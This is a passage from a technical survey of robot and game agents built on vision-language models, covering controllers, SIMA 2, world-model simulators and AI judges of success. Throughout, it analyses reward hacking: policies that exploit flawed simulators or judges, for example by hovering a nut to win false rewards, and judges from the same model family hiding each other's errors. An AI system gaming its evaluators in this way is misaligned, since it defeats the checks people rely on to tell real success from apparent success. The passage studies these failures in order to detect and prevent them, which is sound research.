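The left side is how much the instruction helps to predict the action once the image is known. It can't exceed the right side, which is how uncertain the instruction still is given the image. If two instructions are equally common in training examples with a nut and a peg in view, the right side is 1 bit. If 99 of every 100 such examples carry the instruction to put the nut on the peg, and the rest all carry one other instruction, it is about 0.08 bits, so a controller that ignores the words loses almost nothing in training. *APT* argues that training tends towards such a controller because it is simpler.

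*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested what six such controllers had learned. When the researchers kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, two of the controllers always first closed the gripper where the scene's original task required it. A third, SmolVLA, did so in 167 of 200 attempts. The other three, all from the π family, went to where the requested object had been during training. Because the object was in the same place in this test, they appeared to understand the request.

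The researchers then swapped the requested object with another one. The controllers other than π0.5 went to the requested object's old location in 796 of 800 attempts and never closed the gripper on the object. π0.5 went to the old location in 121 of 200 attempts and to the object in 42. The π controllers had mostly learned to treat an object's name as the name of a location.

This is goal misgeneralisation, as with the peg that always stood on the left. A builder who tested the π controllers only with new requests would have missed it, so builders also have to move the objects when they test.

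The result also limits the advantage of human concepts. Developers build these controllers on pretrained VLMs for their visual and linguistic abilities, as *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) points out. The starting model can probably tell a mug from a bowl wherever they are placed, but training it on movements can produce a policy that doesn't use this ability. The paper introduces task scrubbing, a training method that weakens the influence of visual cues that happened to accompany an instruction.

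A planner can't always correct the controller, even when it detects the mistake. In an example from *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), the planner correctly instructs the controller to grasp the screw, but the controller repeatedly grasps other objects. The planner can instruct it to drop the object, but the next attempt fails in the same way. The paper suggests that a command such as "move up and left" would probably work, because it doesn't depend on the controller recognising a screw.

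More exact commands can fail too. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a system whose planner sent the controller a series of positions to pass through. The controller's movements depended so heavily on the image and the wording that the positions made almost no difference.

### SIMA 2, an agent made from Gemini

Training a language model to produce an agent's movements directly removes the need for a separate controller. *SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes such an agent for video games and other virtual worlds. The agent comes close to the simplest form of goal selection from learned knowledge, since its goal is just an instruction in words.

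The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. It receives the game's on-screen image and an instruction, and outputs key presses, mouse movements, reasoning and replies to the user. It has no access to the game's internal data.

Most of the agent's training material is recorded human play. For some recordings, one person played while following another's live instructions. For others, players described their own play afterwards. Gemini Pro added reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good examples. After learning to imitate this material, the agent trained by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checked for success, for instance by detecting a message on the screen.

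Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2 per cent of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0 per cent, despite considerable work on the prompts. A model can apparently understand an instruction such as "chop down the tree" without being able to carry it out. After training, the agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players in the games it had trained on. It also did better than SIMA 1 in two games it had never played.

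The training cost the model some of its other abilities. The table gives the change in score relative to the original Gemini model:

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

*SIMA 2* calls this a minor regression, though the losses in mathematics and science seem more than minor. The researchers had mixed Gemini's ordinary training data into the game data to limit these losses. None of the three tests measures how well the agent understands a request, so they don't show whether its grasp of human concepts got worse.

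For harder requests, the researchers had Gemini Pro give instructions to the smaller agent. This brings back the handover between the two models, but it worked well in one demonstration. A user told the pair to do the opposite of every later command, and Gemini Pro applied that condition each time, so the character stood still when the user said "jump".

### Gemini as task setter and judge

*SIMA 2* also describes how the agent can keep learning in a new game without human demonstrations. A separate Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task that seems achievable. The agent attempts it, and another Gemini model rates a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

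The rating depends on whether the agent completed the task and how directly it went about it. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The researchers adjusted the rating prompt on a small set of recordings until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts.

Even if the judge agrees with people about which of two attempts is better, that doesn't determine what score should count as success, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged. If the threshold is 50 and the judge gives two attempts 45 and 30, adding 25 to both scores keeps the order that people preferred but turns two failures into two successes.

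The researchers first tried the method on a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent hadn't trained on. The agent initially scored 50 or more on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds, it reached 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. The researchers also tried the method in photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, which were set in cities, and on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes.

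All of these scores came from the same Gemini judge whose ratings were used to produce the training data. Training on those ratings should raise the scores whether the agent gets better at the tasks or at getting high ratings from the judge. The comparison with people has the same weakness, because an agent trained to satisfy a rubric that rewards directness might outscore a person who does the task just as well but looks around on the way.

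One result doesn't depend on the judge. After the agent had practised on tasks that Gemini chose, a person instructed it step by step through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player must build to advance. The agent got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour. The game, rather than a judgment of a video, determines whether a shelter has been built, so the agent had learned some real skills.

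That is good evidence, but it covers one game and doesn't show how much of the rise in the scores was real. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers use better measures of success, relying on on-screen text in ASKA and five human raters per video in other games. They don't report either measure for the agents that trained on Gemini's ratings.

### Errors that a model family can hide

In this arrangement, Gemini models propose the tasks, attempt them and grade the results. Suppose they all have trouble telling a smouldering campfire from one that is out. The agent, told to extinguish the fire, stops while it is still smouldering, and the judge gives it a score of 80. The task setter uses the judge's scores to find weak skills, so it stops assigning campfires. The agent then loses the practice that might have corrected the mistake, and the scores don't show that a mistake was made.

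Errors can also go unnoticed when the task setter omits a task. If it never asks the agent to leave another player's stores alone, the agent gets no practice at doing so, and the results won't include any failures on that task.

Research on text supports the worry about shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same mistakes if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that models favour the outputs of related models even when people rate other outputs as equally good. Nobody has shown that these effects carry over to game videos, but one could test for them where a Gemini model judges a Gemini agent.

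*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) suggests that using a judge from another company may not help much. On pairs of chatbot answers, the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. Between Gemini judges, the figure was 0.40.

If two judges each make errors at a rate $e$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the chance that one judge is wrong when the other is wrong is

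$$e + \rho\,(1-e)$$

If two judges each make errors 10 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the second would catch 90 per cent of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42, it would catch only 52 per cent. Pairing a leading judge with an open-weight one (a model whose parameters anyone can download) gave a correlation of 0.07, which would raise the figure to 84 per cent. However, the open-weight judges in the experiment were less accurate, so they would add more mistakes.

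A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built for grading, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the grading models. This is possibly because all the judges read negation and the scope of a rule too literally, though the data can't distinguish this from other explanations. If so, a judge could misread "a snack that isn't an apple" the same way the planner did and approve the apple.

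*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that a panel of judges cannot identify an error that all its members endorse. Finding such errors requires outside evidence, such as a person's rating or the game's record of what the player has built. In the Genie 3 worlds, a person could still rate the videos, but there is no game program to check because another model generates everything that happens.

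## Having a language model predict what actions will lead to

SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3 worlds, where a model generated everything the agent saw. A robot arm can also use a world model to compare many candidate movements before it makes one. Nobody has to reset the scene after a predicted failure, such as dropping a nut.

This kind of planning needs a transition model $\hat T$, which takes a situation and an action and returns the next situation, and a reward function $\hat R$ for the predicted situations. For plans of $H$ actions, the planner looks for

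$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat R(\hat s_t),\qquad \hat s_t=\hat T(\hat s_{t-1},a_t)$$

where $\hat s_0$ is the real situation at the start. An agent can also practise inside the transition model with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a builder can use it to estimate how often a finished policy would succeed.

A language model can serve as the transition model by describing the next situation in words, or it can write a program that computes it. In a third design, a video model generates pictures of what happens next and a vision-language model (VLM) evaluates them.

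### Predicting the next situation in words

Text games suit the first design because they already describe every situation in words. *From Word to World* (2025) describes a set-up in which the language model receives the agent's action and returns a description of the next state, with a 1 if the task is complete and a 0 if it isn't. The agent uses that description to choose its next action, and the exchange continues without the real game. The builder can put a few examples in the model's prompt or train the model on recordings of real play.

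Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 on recorded steps from text games and called it an "unreliable world simulator". GPT-4 is an old model, but the difficulty remains even when a model is trained for the task. *RLVR-World* (2025) used the same collection of 76,369 steps from 31 games and rewarded a language model for each correct prediction. On 2,954 test steps, the trained model was right 73.6 per cent of the time when the action changed nothing and 33.1 per cent when it changed something. These figures were 34.7 and 8.9 percentage points higher than after ordinary training on examples.

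Overall accuracy was 57.0 per cent, which implies that nothing changed in about 59 per cent of the test steps. A program that always copied the current state would have scored about 59 per cent, slightly more than the trained model, but it would be useless to a planner, which needs to know what actions change. A simulator that predicts each change correctly 33 per cent of the time would get three changes in a row right less than 4 per cent of the time if its errors were independent.

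### Writing the simulator as a program

The second design uses the language model only to build the simulator. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) has a language model write a Python program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. The system runs the program on recorded steps from the real environment and returns the errors to the model, which edits the code. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a search procedure keeps the versions that best match the recordings. This procedure, a Monte Carlo tree search, makes most of its edits to promising versions but still tries others. The resulting programs were good enough to plan with in a range of environments, though the 2024 paper leaves more complex environments to future work.

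A related system, WorldCoder, revises its program as the agent gains experience. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), WorldCoder needs relatively little experience and can adapt to a new environment by editing its existing code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that planning takes little computation because the planner runs the program without calling the language model. Writing and revising the program can still take a lot of computation.

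Recordings can leave a rule undetermined. Suppose that in every recording of the arm placing the nut, it was already holding the nut. A language model might then write this:

```python
def next_state(state, action):
    if action == "pick up nut":
        state.holding = "nut"
    if action == "place nut on peg":
        state.holding = None
        state.nut_on_peg = True
    return state
```

The program fits every recording, but it doesn't check that the arm is holding the nut. If the reward for a nut on the peg is 10 and each step of delay multiplies it by 0.9, picking up the nut and then placing it earns 9. The program wrongly predicts that placing it immediately, with an empty gripper, earns 10, so the planner will choose to do that and earn nothing in the workshop.

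The failed attempt gives the language model a recording that contradicts its program, so the model can add the missing check. As with reward code, a person might also have noticed the omission by reading the program, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) stresses this advantage. Repeating the simulation won't expose a wrong rule, though, because the program gives the same result every time. The program also needs its state as a list of variables, but a workshop camera supplies only pictures.

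### WorldGym, a simulator made of video

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced a system, now known as WorldGym, that works directly with images. It starts with one photograph of the scene and an instruction. The policy outputs movements based on the photograph, and a video model generates the frames that should follow. The policy then responds to those frames as if they came from a camera. At the end, GPT-4o judges from a sample of the frames whether the robot succeeded. The average over many runs is the estimated success rate.

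Quevedo and colleagues trained one video model on recordings from many robots. They reason that all tasks and policies share the same physical world, so recordings of any task can help a model learn how objects behave.

To check the estimates, they ran a policy called OpenVLA in WorldGym and in LIBERO, a conventional simulator. Some of the video model's training data came from this policy, so the model had been trained on similar movements. WorldGym underestimated the policy's success rate on all four groups of tasks, giving an average of 42 per cent when the true average was 67 per cent. They then added random noise to the policy's movements. With the least noise, the policy succeeded 9 per cent of the time, but WorldGym's estimate was 50 per cent. With the most noise, it never succeeded, but the estimate was 12 per cent.

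Quevedo and colleagues note that WorldGym ranked the three noise levels correctly. But comparing the two experiments shows that WorldGym gave the nearly useless noisy policy a higher estimate than the original. The margins of error are wide enough for that reversal to be chance. Still, the overestimate is large, and it occurs on unfamiliar movements, which a policy is likely to try during training.

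The errors probably come more from the video model than from GPT-4o, which judges the videos. GPT-4o seldom mistook a failure for a success in real videos. The researchers conclude that the video model tends to generate false successes when movements are unfamiliar. In some generated videos, an orange disappears or one object turns into another.

### Training a robot inside WorldGym

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, used WorldGym to train a policy that had already learned by imitation. From one starting picture, the policy makes eight imagined attempts of up to 40 steps, and GPT-4o gives each a 1 or a 0. Training then favours the attempts that scored above the group's average:

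$$\hat A_k=\frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward for attempt $k$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts get a 1, those two each have an $\hat A$ of about 1.6 and the other six each have about −0.5. An attempt that succeeded only because the video model made a mistake gets the same 1.6 as a sound one.

The researchers then tested the policies on a real robot, with 50 attempts at each task:

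| Task | Imitation only | Further training in a conventional simulator | Further training in WorldGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

These results are strong because real objects can't disappear and the four tasks were not in the WorldGym training set. The conventional simulator had included copies of these tasks. In this case, most of what the policy learned from imagined video was true of the real world.

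In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained the policy in WorldGym from pictures of the test scenes. Its success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62 to 100 per cent, but it generally got worse at other tasks. They warn that policies could exploit "hallucinated physics" and recommend rigorous safety checks before anyone uses such policies where mistakes are dangerous.

### How closely imagined results match real ones

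Newer video models can be much more accurate than WorldGym was. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as LIBERO did, and its estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The policies were fairly easy to tell apart, though, with success rates from 29 to 85 per cent. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran WorldGym's tasks with five video models, and some of them reversed the real ranking of two policies.

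A model can also predict success rates well in familiar conditions but miss what makes a policy fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models with a conventional simulator. In one test, a policy for handling a bottle always succeeded with the bottle at an angle of −60 degrees and never at −80. Four of the models predicted that turning the bottle from −60 to −80 would raise the success rate, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, 95 per cent of the predicted changes were smaller than the real ones.

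Many of the errors are optimistic. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video showed a clean lift. The paper attributes this to the model having learned mostly from successful attempts, so that it generated the usual outcome. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks look easier than they were. Further training can reduce the problem. *DreamTrue* (2026) cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, mainly by predicting fewer completed tasks after failed grasps.

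### Why a planner finds the errors

Suppose a simulator predicts the next situation correctly 98 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 50 steps in a row right is

$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$$

Errors are usually not independent, because each prediction is the input to the next. For example, a simulator that has lost track of an object will probably get the following steps wrong too. A planner can limit the damage by carrying out only the first few actions, checking what happened, and planning again.

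The 36 per cent applies to a plan chosen without regard to its predicted result. A planner chooses the plan with the best predicted result, so the prediction for the chosen plan is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans for an arm, of which 10 would work, and the simulator is wrong about the final outcome of 2 per cent of them. The simulator will predict success for about 10 good plans and 20 bad ones. Since all of these have the same predicted result, the planner will pick a bad one about two times in three. If only one plan in 1,000 would work, it will pick a bad one about 19 times in 20.

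Wrongly predicting that a good plan will fail does less harm than wrongly predicting that a bad plan will succeed, because the planner can use another good plan. The planner keeps only the most favourable predictions, so searching through more plans doesn't average the errors out.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes this precise. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the real world and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ the total that the simulator predicts. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies for which

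$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi')>J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

so that the simulator prefers the policy that is really worse. WorldGym's estimates for the original and the noisy policy have this form.

The paper proves that exploitable pairs are essentially unavoidable when training can freely adjust a policy's action probabilities. If the simulator and the real world don't rank all policies identically, some small adjustment raises the predicted reward and lowers the real one, though the loss may be too small to matter. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

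The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without a large reversal. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the simulator's probabilities and the real ones for any situation and action. No reversal is larger than $\varepsilon$ in both the real and the predicted totals if the agent's effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

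$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. For a simulator that is right 98 per cent of the time in every situation, $\delta$ is 0.02. If the builder can accept a reversal worth one step's full reward ($\varepsilon=1$), the safe horizon is about 8 steps. At a horizon of 50 steps, the bound on a reversal is nearly 25 points out of a possible 50. These are worst cases, and most simulators will do better. But $\delta$ is itself the error rate in the worst situation, so a simulator that averages 98 per cent accuracy on a benchmark may have a much larger $\delta$ if it errs more often in situations the benchmark seldom includes.

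### Keeping imagined training close to reality

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain that as a policy trains inside a video model, its movements drift away from the recordings the model learned from, so the model's predictions get worse. They start some imagined attempts from pictures taken just before a critical moment, such as a grasp, so that fewer errors build up beforehand. Partway through training, they also record the improved policy in the real environment and use the recordings to update the video model.

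On LIBERO, the method started with a policy that had imitated one demonstration of each task and raised its success rate from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. An earlier method that trained in a video model without these measures reached 50.9 per cent, and training directly in LIBERO with the same number of recorded attempts reached 44.6 per cent. On the longest tasks, the new method raised success from 13.8 to 35.8 per cent, while the earlier one brought no improvement. Updating the video model also helped in *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), raising success on real robots by a further 13.3 per cent on average.

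An update can only correct errors in situations the policy has already reached. *HaWMPO* (2026) tries to detect errors sooner by training another model to estimate how unreliable each imagined clip is, and adjusts the reward accordingly. This should help, but the policy might learn to produce false clips that this other model rates as reliable.

### Predicting an outcome and wanting it

Even a perfect world model doesn't give the agent a goal. It supplies the rules for what follows from an action, but the reward has to come from somewhere else. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* separates the two by defining an environment as everything in the problem except the reward, and a task as everything except those rules.

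Suppose a text simulator compares two plans for the arm. It correctly predicts that both will leave the nut on the peg, but that the faster plan will break the glass gauge and the slower one won't. If the reward covers only the nut and the time taken, the planner will choose the faster plan and break the gauge. The language model could probably generate a statement that people don't want broken gauges, but the planner doesn't use that information. If the reward were for broken glass instead, the planner could use the same simulator to find the plan most likely to break the gauge.

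Human concepts make the goal easier to state. The builder can subtract points whenever the predicted description includes a broken gauge, without defining "broken" in terms of positions and angles. The condition applies to the whole plan, so it can't get lost in passing from a planner to a controller. However, if the simulator's description leaves the gauge out, a plan that breaks it incurs no penalty.

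The difference between predicting results and estimating their value is easy to overlook when one language model does both. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes WebDreamer, an agent that simulates actions on web pages before taking them. It uses a language model both to predict the results and to estimate their value. The model's grasp of what people want can affect which action the agent chooses, but only through the value estimates. Byrnes's planning agents have a similar division between world model and critic.

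### Two models that a policy can exploit

When a VLM judges an imagined video, an error in either the video model or the VLM can give a policy a false reward. The video model might show the nut passing through the solid tip of the peg and coming to rest around it, so that the VLM reports success and is right about the video. Or the video model might correctly show the nut hovering above the peg, and the VLM might wrongly classify this as success.

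Let $w$ be the chance that the video model turns a real failure into an imagined success, and $j$ the chance that the judge accepts an imagined failure. If the judge accepts every imagined success, the chance that a failure earns the reward is

$$w+(1-w)\,j$$

With both at 5 per cent, it is 9.75 per cent. Training can raise this figure, because it favours whatever movements produce either error.

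Gumbsch and colleagues trained an arm on the nut-and-peg task using a VLM judge like WorldGym's but a conventional simulator, so only the judge could cause a failure. The judge's rewards rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. World-Gymnast avoided this outcome on its four real tasks, perhaps because its policy started out fairly competent and trained for only one or two days.

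To find out which model is wrong, a builder can repeat the imagined movements on a real robot and give the judge the real video. If the robot fails but the judge still reports success, the judge is wrong. If the judge reports failure, the video model probably showed something that didn't happen.

Some developers also train the video model itself by reinforcement learning, with an evaluator scoring its videos. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) found that such videos could score highly while violating the task they were supposed to show. If a robot then practised in that video model, an error in the evaluator could affect both the robot's policy and its simulated world, because both would have been trained towards high scores.

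## Testing the judge before the agent trains on it

A builder can find many of a judge's mistakes before training by testing it on recordings of attempts whose outcomes people already know. How much the test reveals depends on which recordings the builder chooses and how they count the errors.

### What one accuracy figure hides

For a judge that answers yes or no, the true-positive rate is the share of real successes it accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of real failures it rejects. The failures it accepts are false positives, so the false-positive rate is one minus the true-negative rate.

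Suppose a robot arm early in training puts the nut on the peg in 2 per cent of its attempts, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed and 980 fail. The judge rewards 18 of the successes and 98 of the failures, so only about 16 per cent of the rewarded attempts (18 of 116) are real successes. Yet the judge is right about 900 of the 1,000 attempts, an accuracy of 90 per cent. A judge that rejected every attempt would have an accuracy of 98 per cent, but the arm would learn nothing from it.

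The share of rewarded attempts that are real successes is the judge's precision. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates are $t$ and $f$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

The same judge's precision rises to 50 per cent when the arm succeeds in a tenth of its attempts, and to 90 per cent when it succeeds in half of them. Testing a judge on recordings of a skilled robot therefore gives a much higher precision than the judge will have when a robot is starting to learn.

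To have a precision of 90 per cent from the start, this judge could accept only about 0.2 per cent of failures. If a judge correctly rejects all $n$ failures in a test, the builder can be 95 per cent confident that its false-positive rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.2 per cent therefore requires a test with about 1,500 failures, all of which the judge correctly rejects.

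Low precision doesn't necessarily prevent learning, though. The average reward per attempt is $f+(t-f)\,p$, or $0.1+0.8p$ here. If the judge's errors are random, the average reward rises from 0.116 to 0.5 as the arm's success rate rises from 2 to 50 per cent. Training still pushes the arm towards putting the nut on the peg, but more attempts are needed to distinguish a better policy from a lucky one.

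Errors that follow a pattern are much worse than random ones. Suppose one failure in ten ends with the nut held just above the peg, and the judge accepts all of these and rejects every other failure. Its false-positive rate is still 10 per cent. But holding the nut above the peg earns a reward of 1 every time, while a real success earns 0.9 on average, so an arm that maximises reward will learn to hover there. To detect this, the builder has to count errors separately for each kind of failure.

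### False rewards and missed successes

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined which kind of error harms learning more. They trained agents in three games where rewards are rare. A walkthrough supplied a list of instructions, and a CLIP model, trained further on recordings from each game, rewarded the agent for following them. For comparison, some agents got no extra reward, and others got a reward that didn't involve language, for reaching unfamiliar situations.

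In Minigrid, the agent had to visit objects in a set order. It scored 24.9 without extra rewards, 55.5 with the reward for novelty, and only 12.4 and 19.4 with two versions of the CLIP judge. CLIP's rewards also lowered performance overall in Crafter, a survival game, and made little difference in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

These results don't show which kind of error was responsible, so Huang and colleagues built an artificial judge whose errors they could control. One version left out some of the rewards for reaching a subgoal. The other gave all of those rewards, plus a single reward of 0.1 at each of certain other places on the map. The false rewards hurt the agents more than the missing ones did. The comparison is inexact because the researchers measured missing rewards as a percentage of the rewarded places and false rewards as a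 percentage of the whole map.

Their theoretical explanation treats the judge's score as an estimate $h(s)$ of the reward still to come from situation $s$. Using hints based on this estimate can leave the agent with a worse policy, and earlier work had put an upper limit on that loss:

$$\text{Bias}\le(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right)$$

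Here $V^*$ is the best achievable value, $\tilde V^*$ is the same quantity once the hints are part of the reward, and a smaller $\beta$ gives the hints more weight. The first sum covers the situations that the best policy $\pi^*$ passes through. Underestimates raise it, but a missed success only removes a hint, so they never raise it above its value when the judge gives no hints. The second sum covers the situations that the agent's own policy $\pi$ visits, and overestimates raise it. A false reward can keep drawing the agent back to the wrong situations, which makes this sum grow further.

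An upper limit doesn't prove that false positives always do more harm. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their very sparse rewards may exaggerate the effect, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can help an agent explore.

They also tested the judge on recordings they had altered by playing videos backwards, adding "do not" to instructions, swapping the order of two joined tasks, or cutting one of the two tasks out of the video. The judge still gave high scores to many of these recordings, even though it had been trained on similar examples labelled as failures. A builder can make such tests from existing recordings with almost no effort.

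One of their findings suggests that even a very precise judge can fail. On test recordings from Crafter, a judge had a precision of 98 per cent, but the agent it trained did badly. There are two reasons to be cautious about this. First, the published table also gives a true-positive rate of 97 per cent and an F1 score, a standard combination of precision and true-positive rate, of 0.85. By the usual formula, these two values imply a precision of about 76 per cent, unless the researchers averaged the figures in different ways. Second, the researchers found that the Crafter walkthrough itself held the agent back, because it gave no guidance on what to do when zombies attacked.

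The proposed remedy, BiMI, rewards each instruction only once, and only when the similarity score is above a high threshold. It also reduces the reward for any instruction that the judge marks as fulfilled too often. On Minigrid, BiMI raised one judge's result from 12.4 to 37.5, still well below the 55.5 from the novelty reward alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI with the novelty reward scored 0.267, compared with 0.174 for novelty alone. On Crafter, BiMI without the novelty reward worsened results.

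Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that most known successes would pass. This limits how many successes are missed, but it does not guarantee a limit on how many failures pass. Controlling these false positives requires recordings of failures too.

### A benchmark for robot judges

Large collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *RoboReward* describes two ways to turn these successes into failures without filming anything new. One keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a robot has put a pepper in a pot, the same video shows partial progress towards putting the pepper on a shelf and no progress towards cleaning the pot. The other cuts the video short without changing the instruction.

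GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the new instructions, a smaller model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked that each one matched its grade from 1 to 5. The researchers added recordings from RoboArena, a collection of robot attempts that includes real failures and grades from human evaluators. They used 45,072 examples to train two judges, RoboReward 4B and 8B, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the benchmark, RoboRewardBench, a person checked every example and discarded those with wrong grades, leaving 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot.

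Without the training examples made from successes, the smaller judge's average error on the benchmark rose from 0.845 grades to 1.450, although its error on RoboArena hardly changed. Leaving out only the shortened videos gave an error of 1.075.

The researchers compared 22 models, including two of their own, by mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's grade and the correct one. The table shows ten of the models.

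| Judge | Mean error, whole benchmark | Mean error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.991 | 0.848 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.485 | 1.830 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

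If all five grades were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2, so most of these judges were only moderately better than a fixed guess. All but the two RoboReward models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its accuracy, because it helped make the benchmark's grades and the people who checked them could see its explanation for each one. On RoboArena, where human evaluators had set the grades, it did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B, the model RoboReward 8B was built from. RoboReward 8B may also have benefited from training on grades made the same way as the benchmark's, but it had the lowest error on RoboArena too.

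A judge's average error is a poor predictor of its error on a particular robot. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one collection of pick-and-place recordings and 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot handling towels. Its error was 1.20 on a collection of household tasks such as making coffee, while Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked twelfth overall, had an error of 0.10 on the same collection.

The mean error also doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from harmful ones. Suppose eight failed attempts all deserve a 1. One judge gives each a 2, and another gives six a 1 and two a 5. Both have a mean error of 1, but the second rewards a quarter of the failures as perfect successes.

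Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made this serious kind of mistake. It gave a 5 when the robot missed a drawer handle and the drawer stayed closed, but a 2 when the robot opened the drawer. It also gave a 5 to a video that ended with a toy monkey held above the towel where the robot was supposed to put it. The researchers then asked the model to describe the videos. Its description of the closed-drawer video included a firm grasp on the handle and a pull, neither of which was clear in the video. Asking a judge for a description can therefore help a builder find out what it got wrong.

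### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better robot

A benchmark like this is useful to a builder only if judges with lower error also train better agents. *RoboReward* tested this on three simulated tasks. The researchers saved versions of a judge at different stages of its training, measured each version's error on recordings it had not trained on, and then used that version to train a robot. The correlation between the judge's accuracy and the robot's final performance was 0.83. This is encouraging, but the test recordings came from the same simulated tasks as the judge's training data, and the judges were all versions of one model.

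In the same simulations, judges that graded progress trained robots nearly as well as the true reward did, while a judge that learned only to recognise success or failure did noticeably worse.

The researchers also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using three sources of reward. These are its success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Put the monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
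| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The ranking matches the benchmark, and the starting success rates were low enough for false positives to matter. But the optimisation pressure was mild. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, or about 86 full-length attempts. Training also adjusted only the random noise that the pretrained policy turns into movements, and left the policy unchanged. This probably limited the robot to movements close to those it had learned by imitation, which gave it less chance to find strange behaviour that the judge would accept.

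Gumbsch and colleagues used the same judge, RoboReward 8B, to train simulated robots on *Meta-World* tasks, but it didn't produce a useful policy. Changing how they converted its grades into rewards didn't help. They suspect the judge doesn't transfer well to their simulator because it was trained on recordings of real robots. Although the judge had placed first on a benchmark, it still needed to be tested in the new setting before being used there.

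### Adjusting the instruction to suit the judge

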